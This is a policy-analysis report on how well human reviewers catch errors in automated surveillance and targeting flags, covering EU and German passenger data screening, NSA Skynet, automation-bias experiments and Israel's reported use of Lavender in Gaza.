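Suppose that the 10-minute reviewers reject 95% of wrong flags and the 20-second reviewers reject 80%. These rates are only illustrative, because the effect of review time on accuracy varies with the type of label. The slower review then clears 1,500 more people and takes about 1,626 more hours, or 65 minutes for each additional person cleared. A manager who switches to the faster review saves 97% of the staff time. The agency sees the savings in its budget at once, but the 1,500 people probably never learn that reviewers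 upheld a wrong flag against them, and the agency learns of it only if someone tests the reviewers.

### Mistakes that reviewing flags cannot fix

The reviewers never see the 10 people the system missed, and they reject four or five of the 90 correct flags, so the agency finds about 86 of the 100 people it wanted.

Searching for the missing 10 by hand is not practical, because they are spread among almost 10 million unflagged people, about one in every million. At 10 minutes a record, an analyst reading at random would need roughly 100 working years to find one of them, and would examine the private lives of about a million uninvolved people in the process. Auditors can still have other good reasons to sample unflagged records.

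The agency could instead lower the score at which the system raises a flag. Analysts have a strong incentive to favour this. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) quotes earlier research which found that intelligence analysts generally regard a missed case as the most serious error, and that they probably tolerate more false alarms when a case is urgent or the stakes are high. Suppose a lower threshold finds five of the missing 10 but raises the false-positive rate to 0.5%. The system then produces about 50,000 wrong flags, and reviewing each for 10 minutes takes over 8,300 hours. Staff who could cope before would have to rush or let a backlog build up. Janjeva and colleagues add that too many false positives can draw investigators away from the real culprits.

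Reviewers also correct fewer errors when they rely on the same misleading data as the software. In the worked example, every wrong flag was equally easy to reject. Suppose instead that 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong flags have an obvious flaw, such as a phone number that has changed hands, and that the other 2,000 concern people whose records look like a suspect's, such as journalists, relatives or tradesmen. Reviewers who see only those records might reject 99% of the obvious mistakes but only 20% of the difficult ones. They would then approve 80 of the obvious mistakes and 1,600 of the difficult ones.

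Their overall rejection rate would be 83%, but 95% of the mistakes they missed would concern people whose innocence was not visible on the screen. A second reviewer looking at the same screen would add little. If two reviewers each independently rejected 95% of wrong flags, only 25 of the original 10,000 would remain, but reviewers with the same records tend to make the same mistakes. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a business register, would probably help more than adding a third reviewer.

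Sometimes the record itself is wrong. Members of parliament from Die Linke, in questions to the German government about air passenger data, observed that many records concern people who booked a flight but never took it. A reviewer can correctly confirm that such a booking belongs to a wanted person, but the police will still wait at the gate for someone who is not on the plane.

### What happened to air passengers

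In EU air passenger screening, staff must review every software match before passing it on to the authorities. The European Commission (2020) evaluated the system's first years and reported that in 2018 the software flagged 0.25% of passengers and staff passed on 0.04%. In 2019 the shares were 0.59% and 0.11%, or about 5,900 and 1,100 of every million passengers.

In its 2022 judgment on the system, the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded from these figures that at least five in six matches had proved incorrect on review. That fits 2018, when staff discarded 84% of matches, but the 2019 figures give about 81%, slightly below five in six. The Court held that missed suspects and false matches limited the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime but did not make it unsuitable. It added that this suitability "essentially depends" on the manual check working properly.

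The percentages measure how many matches staff discarded, which is a rough guide to how many were wrong. The European Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who shares a name with someone in a database. However, some governments also told staff not to forward matches for offences outside the directive, so a discarded match could have identified the right person. Staff could also have forwarded matches that were wrong, and the percentages do not measure how often they made either mistake.

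Germany publishes more about the steps that follow. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) contains the government's reply to Die Linke's questions about 2025, and its *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) has the equivalent figures for 2024. Frequent flyers count more than once in the passenger totals.

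| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases flagged | 214,240 | 247,042 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |
| Posts in the passenger data unit | 93 | 100 |

German reviewers kept a much larger share than reviewers across the EU did in 2018 and 2019, but this does not mean that the German software was more accurate. In 2025, 76,204 of the referrals concerned wanted objects, and the government has no figures on their outcomes. That leaves about 24,200 referrals, if the government counted both totals the same way. In 12,819 cases, officers found the passenger, confirmed that this was the person sought and took some action, from an open check to an arrest. The rest were not necessarily all reviewers' errors, since some of those passengers may never have boarded.

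A change in counting method can also look like an improvement. An earlier Bundestag paper recorded 441,608 technical hits for 2022, of which 87,845, or about 20%, remained after the manual check. The later figures count cases, and one case can contain several hits on the same passenger. The apparent doubling of the remaining share therefore does not show that the software or the reviewers improved.

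The German unit appears to have a manageable workload. It had about 2,470 flagged cases for each post in 2025. If all staff worked 1,600 hours that year and only reviewed cases, they would have had 39 minutes for each one. The actual time must have been shorter, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search past passenger data. It could cope partly because the software flagged only about 0.14% of passengers.

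About 98% of the 2025 cases came from comparisons with databases, where the reviewer mostly checks whether two records concern the same person or object. Only 4,615 came from patterns, which are combinations of travel details meant to pick out suspicious journeys; Germany had 83 active patterns in October 2025. A pattern match is much closer than a database match to a label such as "associate of a suspect", because a person can fit the pattern and still have an innocent reason for the trip. The government did not publish how many pattern matches reviewers upheld, so the German figures are of little use for judging how well people check labels that depend on context.

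Critics often point to how few arrests the system produces. heise online's *Surveillance of travel routes* contrasts the 1,525 arrests in 2024 with the 548 million data sets that Germany analysed. This exaggerates the gap, because airlines can send several data sets for the same passenger and flight. There was about one arrest per 100,000 passengers, the same as the base rate in the worked example. Arrests are also only one of the outcomes that the police want. Still, the comparison gives a sense of how many uninvolved travellers have their data processed for each person the system helps to catch.

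### Skynet's error rates

The NSA's Skynet slides, which became public in 2015, date from 2012, so they are evidence about an early system, not current tools. They are still useful because they give error rates for the kind of search in which an agency has no list of names to match and looks for people in a hidden role, in this case terrorist couriers.

The slides reported error rates at a setting that missed half of the couriers. At that setting, one version of the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of people, and a version trained on more data wrongly flagged 0.008%. Applied to 55 million people, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 wrong flags.

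The lower rate is less than a tenth of the one in the worked example, but it doesn't solve the problem. If there had been 100 couriers in the population, the better model would have found 50 of them and wrongly flagged 4,400 other people, a precision of about 1%. Reviewers who kept 95% of correct flags and rejected 95% of wrong ones would have raised the precision to about 18%, but they would not have seen the 50 couriers the model missed.

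Even these estimates depend on very little data, because the NSA had only a handful of known couriers. Nobody could have been confident that the model would miss exactly half of the unknown ones. The slides also do not show how many flags analysts reviewed or what evidence they used. Analysts might have reviewed only the highest-ranked names, which would have reduced their workload and the number of innocent people scrutinized, but also the chance of finding a courier lower on the list. The Al Jazeera journalist whom the program flagged would have been among the difficult cases described above.

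### Reading a file is also an intrusion

Reviewing a flag requires reading about the person it concerns. In the worked example, that means opening files on about 10,000 people of no intelligence interest. Careful review intrudes on each of them more than hasty review does, because the extra evidence that makes reviewers more accurate also shows them more of the person's private life. An analyst can clear the mechanic only by finding out what he does for a living, and perhaps by listening to more of his calls. Somebody may have to read a family's messages about a child's death to establish that a post containing the word *shahid* mourns the child.

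In its 2020 evaluation, the European Commission argued that a false match interferes with a passenger's rights more than storage does, because staff never see data that remain in the database. It therefore defended keeping passenger data for five years, arguing that engineers could use the old records to refine the search criteria and reduce false matches. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that transferring, keeping and accessing the data each interfere with privacy, even if the person suffers no inconvenience. It also noted that a false match leads staff to analyse the passenger's data carefully, and considered this when assessing how serious the interference was.

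A British case puts more weight on human attention. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. He won his appeal in 2020 on other grounds, but lost the argument about the balance between his privacy and the public interest. According to Janjeva and colleagues, the reasoning was that scanning a face that matches nobody is a passive function of the system, and that the system intrudes materially on someone's privacy only if it flags them as a possible match and an officer then reviews the match.

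Bridges also wanted the Court of Appeal to consider the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that his complaint concerned only the effect on him, which was negligible. They wrote that the assessment was "not a question of simple multiplication" and that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because other people experience it too.

If the same reasoning applied to the worked example, the automated search of 10 million people would count as very little intrusion, and almost all of the intrusion would fall on the 10,090 people whose files an analyst opened. Human review would then be the system's main source of intrusion as well as its main safeguard. To protect privacy, an agency would have to focus on reducing wrong flags, because each one would intrude on someone's privacy even if the reviewer rejected it.

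The legal scholar Bernard Keenan objects that this overlooks scale. As Janjeva and colleagues report his argument, facial recognition effectively places large groups under surveillance, and intrusions that seem negligible for each person can add up to something disproportionate. The objection is persuasive for bulk data. If small intrusions never added up, searching 10 million people would be no worse than searching one. Parliament evidently saw a difference. The Investigatory Powers Act singles out bulk personal datasets for particular consideration because most people in them are unlikely to be of intelligence interest.

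The court's position is easier to defend as a ruling on one man's claim, because courts hearing human rights claims usually ask whether the state has infringed the claimant's own rights. That approach does not prevent a minister or an overseer from considering everyone affected before approving a system. The facts also differ, because the South Wales system automatically deleted faces it did not match, whereas an intelligence agency may keep a dataset and search it again with new software.

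Practitioners disagree about the comparison too. Janjeva and colleagues spoke to 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement, in interviews and focus groups in 2022 and 2023. One government lawyer accepted that selection by machine invades privacy but thought it important that, at first, no human is conscious of the information. A law enforcement lawyer first asked whether a person would be allowed to do the same thing, and thought that if not, a computer should not do it either. If a person would be allowed to do it, the lawyer thought automation would "perhaps" make it less intrusive.

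*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) reports on a citizens' panel and a representative survey of more than 3,000 UK adults. It found that people did not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and that they cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion. A Northumbria University press release about the same research, *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security*, adds that people did not see automation as inherently more intrusive either.

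Support depended more on what the data was used for. Almost 80% supported collecting and processing personal data to investigate terrorism and serious crime, but only 42% supported using it to create automated tools that predict future behaviour, and 28% opposed this. Support also varied with age. Half of 18- to 34-year-olds supported national security agencies processing public social media posts, compared with 61% of people aged 55 and over.

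The survey recorded opinions, and the researchers found that most people knew little about the agencies' powers or who oversees them, so it cannot settle whether a machine's search is a lesser intrusion. It does weaken any claim that the public will accept bulk analysis simply because nobody reads most of the data. The 33 members of the panel supported machine learning provided there were assurances about accuracy, fairness, safeguards and human oversight. They seem to have been willing to accept some human reading in exchange for fewer mistakes.

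### Planning for inspection

Janjeva and colleagues turned these concerns into a framework of questions for anyone who proposes or approves an automated tool. They wrote it for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The framework covers six groups of factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. It guides discussion but does not determine whether a tool is proportionate.

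The questions on human inspection cover when a person looks at intermediate results, how many automated filters have run by then, and whether a person could understand those results. They also cover whether a filter's output feeds another system or decision before anyone has inspected it.

Users of the framework should also ask whether they know how uncertain the algorithm is, and how that uncertainty affects the volume and sensitivity of the data that people must inspect. They should then ask whether the inspection is feasible, how much data staff can review, and how many reviewers the agency needs. An agency planning the search of 10 million people would have to acknowledge that it needed 1,680 hours of staff time, or explain why 20 seconds a case was enough.

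Janjeva and colleagues use graphs to illustrate how the volume of material for inspection rises with the algorithm's uncertainty. They assume that results always need some human inspection, even when that uncertainty is zero, so the curves start above zero. On that assumption, better software can reduce the intrusion from human reading but cannot eliminate it.

The framework also recommends considering the cumulative effect of automated systems that feed into one another. One tool's wrong flag can become another tool's input, and a reviewer may then mistake the two outputs for independent evidence. But none of the framework's questions on human inspection covers how often the inspectors are right. An agency could answer all of them satisfactorily, hire enough analysts and give each one 10 minutes per case, and still not know whether its reviewers reject 95% of wrong flags or 20%.

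## What do experiments show about automation bias in intelligence work?

Researchers can measure how many of a machine's mistakes people catch more easily than agencies can, because they plant the mistakes themselves. Since the 1990s, such experiments have repeatedly shown that people follow wrong advice from machines and overlook problems that machines fail to flag. How often this happens varies a great deal with the task. Very few published experiments resemble intelligence work, and in the closest ones, participants had to identify aircraft.

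### Errors in the cockpit

In the 1990s the aviation industry was automating more of the work of flying, partly to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied whether automation also created new errors. They traced automation bias to people using a machine's prompts as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

*Automation*, Skitka's late-1990s report to NASA, describes a test with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka told the students that the aid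 could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. These were omission errors, and the comparison shows that the aid caused most of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average they guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right (the true figure was 94%), so they did not think it was infallible.

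Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. The aid's help with ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. However, the students would have scored about the same by obeying the aid every time. Someone who looked only at the totals would not notice how poorly they had checked it. In intelligence work, the machine's errors involve people it has mislabelled or missed, and an improvement in average accuracy does not help them.

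Professional experience does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had trained pilots fly simulated flights in airline-style cockpits with computerised displays, where they could make both kinds of error. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a NASA study of two-pilot crews, and in a follow-up with students, a second person watching the same display reduced neither kind of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits to argue that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users.

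### Where the evidence stands in 2026

The early studies used conventional automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools, including in medical diagnosis. It adds that evidence from tasks involving generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, and that the size and persistence of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

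Two of its other examples are relevant to analysts who work with AI every day. In one study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those it suggested. An analyst who edits a machine's draft about a suspect could come to share its interpretation while correcting its wording. In the other, three months after clinicians began using AI, they had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. If analysts lose skill in the same way, they will be less able to check the software independently.

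The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives most prominence to an experiment with 2,784 online participants. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each participant ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure attributed to AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand to control the errors. They scored answers for only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

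Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more of the errors. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra work led them to reject fewer wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result, but these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A bonus payment for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

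The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise. For an analyst reviewing the mechanic's file, noticing a mistyped phone number is similarly easier than realising that "associate of a suspect" is the wrong description of a tradesman who wants to be paid.

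Beck and colleagues had no group that checked the tables without an AI suggestion, so the 31% does not show how much of the failure came from deference to the AI and how much from the difficulty of the task. A wrongly labelled person suffers the same consequence either way. If reviewers rejected only 31% of the 10,000 wrong flags in the earlier search for 100 people, 6,900 would remain. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because emissions tables and intelligence files may differ in difficulty.

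### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment set in a national security context. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw a partly obscured picture for seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided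 at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than one described as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They compared this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject. To test this, they combined answers about knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single index.

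The results followed the predicted curve. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores had a 20% probability of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. These estimates hold other characteristics, such as age and education, constant.

However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they relied on AI too much. Changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to switch when an extensively tested system disagrees.

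Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that knowledge of AI improved these choices. Among people who had done badly in practice and then changed their answer on an algorithm's advice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That supports the idea that informed users are more selective. But the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so those with high AI background scores may have differed in other ways too. Three-quarters of respondents also scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to roughly 0.9, so the estimates for high scores are less certain than those for the middle of the range.

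Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This suggests that knowing the subject may protect a reviewer as much as knowing about AI. For example, an analyst who speaks the mechanic's dialect can check the label against their own judgement.

### Cadets and civilians

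In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

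Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could verify those answers by looking carefully. They counted an automation bias error when a participant changed an answer to follow wrong advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
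| Adjusted probability when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two sets of error rates differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% figures are shares of all trials, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures cover only trials with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the rates. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI.

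The adjusted figures are more useful for judging a safeguard because they show what happens when the machine is wrong. Cadets gave way to about one in 12 pieces of wrong advice, and the public to more than one in six. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%. The public's interval, 15.0% to 21.3%, does not overlap with it, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

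The rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public probably understate how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice matched any wrong first answer and gave the participant no reason to change it. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 10% of correct first answers among cadets and 35% among the public. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and the pictures were clear.

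An agency also cannot treat 8.3% as the share of wrong labels that would pass review. A participant who began with the wrong answer and kept it after the AI agreed did not count as making an automation bias error, although the final answer was still wrong. The equivalent in an agency would be an analyst who independently suspected the mechanic and then accepted the label.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials (229 and 718 cases), and conclude that people were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But if the advice was right in about half of the trials, both groups rejected roughly 90% of the correct advice they received. Given their practice scores, neither group can have started with the wrong answer that often.

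The likely explanation is that participants counted as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. The totals almost certainly include many such trials, so the 45% is not a usable estimate of algorithm aversion, and the two groups' similar figures do not show that they were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

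The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is a firmer result, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25). But in the analysis of trials with wrong advice, neither AI background nor practice accuracy had a statistically significant effect, and the gap between the groups remained. If knowledge of AI were the main protection, as the earlier curve suggests, it should have accounted for more of the gap.

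The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey for a small amount of course credit, and those who volunteered may have been more careful than the rest. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a good reason to think the pictures were equally hard in both years, but a weaker one to think people were still as willing to accept AI advice.

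Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched public responded to both descriptions in nearly the same way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. The result therefore shows that cadets responded to information about reliability, which can help an agency only if the information it gives analysts is true.

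### Faces, and answers that come first

In the aircraft experiments, participants gave an answer before they received advice. A reviewer in an agency usually sees the label first and may never form an independent view. Face-matching experiments, in which participants decide whether two photographs show the same person, are closer to that situation. They also use a type of personal data that agencies handle.

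In an early experiment, the psychologists Fysh and Bindemann showed participants pairs of faces alongside the decisions of a fictitious algorithm, which was right in 60% of cases, wrong in 20% and undecided in 20%. Participants were more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that they followed its decisions despite instructions to ignore them. A match score may therefore still influence an analyst who has decided to disregard it.

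In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision about whether the faces matched, attributed to either a computer or another person. The decision shifted their ratings, and its influence did not depend on the supposed source.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, too, human advice changed people's minds. Respondents switched most often after advice from a well-tested human analyst, though they preferred the AI when both kinds of adviser were still in testing. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to defer to an answer someone else has already given. If so, having a junior analyst assign the labels instead would not solve the problem. Software still makes it more serious, because one system can give every reviewer the same mistaken suggestion.

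The algorithm's influence also grows when people have less information. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision affected people's judgements more when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people also rely more on the software when they are short of time. Both results are worrying for intelligence work, where audio may be noisy, photographs blurred and review queues long. Reviewers are then most likely to defer to the software when its evidence is also poorest.

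In experiments that used scores from a real face recognition system, participants were still more accurate with its help than without it. Ideally, the person corrects the software's errors and accepts its answer when their own is wrong, so that the two together outperform either one alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* notes that the few experiments on such teams have found results far from that ideal. As its title says, the software does help with rare mismatches. This matters in identity checks, where most pairs of photographs show the same person and checkers can miss the rare pair that doesn't.

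These studies are the best experimental evidence on any of the three labels in the mechanic's file or the *shahid* example. They concern identity matches, which are the easiest of the three to score because a researcher can know the right answer in advance.

### The missing experiments on analysts

None of the experiments above tested serving intelligence analysts on contextual labels about people, and very few published studies have, if any. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which military personnel said they trusted AI but held conservative views about its proper use. Such attitudes are weak evidence of how people handle a wrong output. Dstl's experiments with analysts, which disappointed its own researchers, do not fill this gap.

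| Experiment | Participants | Task | How often the machine was right | Measured omission errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skitka | 80 students | Monitoring a simulated flight | 88 of 100 events | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | Checking emissions figures | 3 of the 7 scored tables | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Identifying aircraft | About half of the advice | No |
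| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Identifying aircraft | About half of the advice | No |

The lack of evidence on omission errors is a particular problem for intelligence work. In the aircraft task, every participant looked at every aircraft, so none could go unseen because the AI failed to mention it. Analysts who work from a ranked list, however, depend on the software to bring people to their attention. Skitka's students missed far more events when they had an aid, even though the gauges were in front of them throughout. An analyst whose screen shows only the top 50 names has even less chance of noticing the suspect's real accomplice at number 400.

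The machine's accuracy in these experiments also differed from what many reviewers would encounter. In the earlier search for 100 people among 10 million, less than 1% of flags were correct. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Analysts who see 100 wrong flags for every correct one might therefore develop algorithm aversion and start dismissing flags without reading them. Analysts who use a reliable transcription or summary tool would be more likely to stop checking its output. One agency could have both problems at once, and a single figure for automation bias would not be an accurate measure of either.

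Analysts might do better than the participants in these studies because they know their subject and their profession teaches them to question sources. The cadets' results also suggest that a selected and trained group can resist wrong advice better than the public. But analysts might also do worse, because they generally see the software's answer first, the evidence is often incomplete, and many regard a missed threat as the worst mistake they can make. Fear of missing a threat encourages them to uphold a doubtful flag even when they have little faith in the software. An experiment would have to distinguish this caution from automation bias, because both would lead the analyst to approve the wrong label.

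Researchers could run a more informative study without exposing anyone's private life by writing fictional case files, having specialists agree on the correct labels beforehand, and giving the files to serving analysts with realistic time limits. One group would work without software, which would show how many errors come from the difficulty of the cases. Another would see labels with about the same precision as the agency's real system, and some files would contain a relevant person the software failed to flag. Agencies may already have run such tests, but they have not published results that outsiders could use to estimate how often an analyst would clear the mechanic.

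## How has human review worked in real operations?

Accounts of real operations describe things that no experiment has reproduced, such as what superiors told reviewers to check and what happened after somebody noticed a mistake. These accounts come mostly from leaks, lawsuits and journalists' interviews, so they seldom include an error rate, and the organisations involved dispute some of them.

### Lavender

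The closest public case to the mechanic's label comes from the war in Gaza, where the consequences were far worse than a refused visa. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the army used software called Lavender to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The air force then bombed many of them at home, often with their families.

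The officers said that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Its developers trained it on data about known militants, and it scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, after its own investigation, that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. In a war, people with no link to any armed group also flee their homes and change phones, and the mechanic's message about using a new number would have looked much the same.

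At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and judged it right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said that for supposed junior militants, he checked only that the target was a man, for instance from his voice, on the assumption that the armed wings had no women. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.

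The voice check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed on in this second way. The check also could not show that a target was a police officer, a civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to select civilians who communicated in similar ways.

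At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, but the sample is not strong enough to support such a precise figure. B. said that when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores, for whom the software was presumably less accurate. +972 describes the 90% in one place as the share affiliated with Hamas and in another as the share in its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so the share in the military wing could have been lower.

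The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a rebuttal last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. It maintains that nobody may be identified as a target solely because they appear in the database. The table compares the three accounts. The Post's figures for review time also cover Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings and other sites.

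| Question | +972's officers | The Washington Post's sources | The IDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did Lavender produce? | A score for almost everyone in Gaza | A score for the likelihood of belonging to a militant group | Organised links between existing sources |
| What did a reviewer have to confirm? | That a supposed junior militant was male | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, later one, and sometimes none | That the person met the legal definition of a target |
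| How long did it take? | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours | Not stated |
| Who else had to approve? | Officers still had to consider expected civilian deaths | A senior officer and a military lawyer, before a target entered the army's target bank | An authorised intelligence officer, then an operational commander |

Much of the disagreement is between what the rules required and what officers did. An army can require an independent examination of every target while some of its units skip it, so the IDF's description of its procedures does not refute the officers' accounts. It is harder to explain why the IDF told the Guardian that it did not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", when three people familiar with the software told the Post that it gave each person a score predicting this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary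 from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

In a footnote to their later study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the account of checks lasting seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Their source appears to be the Post's investigation, which gives a longer range of review times. But the investigation also reports that some soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's output at all, and that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. It is therefore evidence against 20 seconds as a general figure, but it supports the claim that the army sometimes skipped meaningful review.

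Commanders' choices are still a large part of the explanation. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", though he warned against jumping to conclusions while the army gave no independent access. Reuters cited a New York Times finding that the army had let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Officers who spoke to +972 described superiors shouting for more targets and a targeting threshold that changed with demand. Officers were therefore accepting more doubtful cases while examining each one less.

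Automation bias only partly explains this, because the officers knew that Lavender made mistakes. One said that the army "treated" those mistakes "statistically". B. had more trust in the software than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point about the danger of leaving such decisions to grieving people, but consistent scoring does not make it acceptable to bomb everyone above a certain score. An officer who relied on Lavender exactly as much as its accuracy warranted would still have approved wrong targets, because the protocol required almost no other checks.

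A shortage of staff does not fully explain the protocol either. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre. If all of them had reviewed Lavender's 37,000 names, 20-second checks would have taken each soldier about 41 minutes in total, and half-hour checks about 62 hours, or eight working days. The real burden would have been heavier, because many of the soldiers had other work and new names kept arriving. Even so, the army had many options between 20 seconds and the five hours that the longest reviews took.

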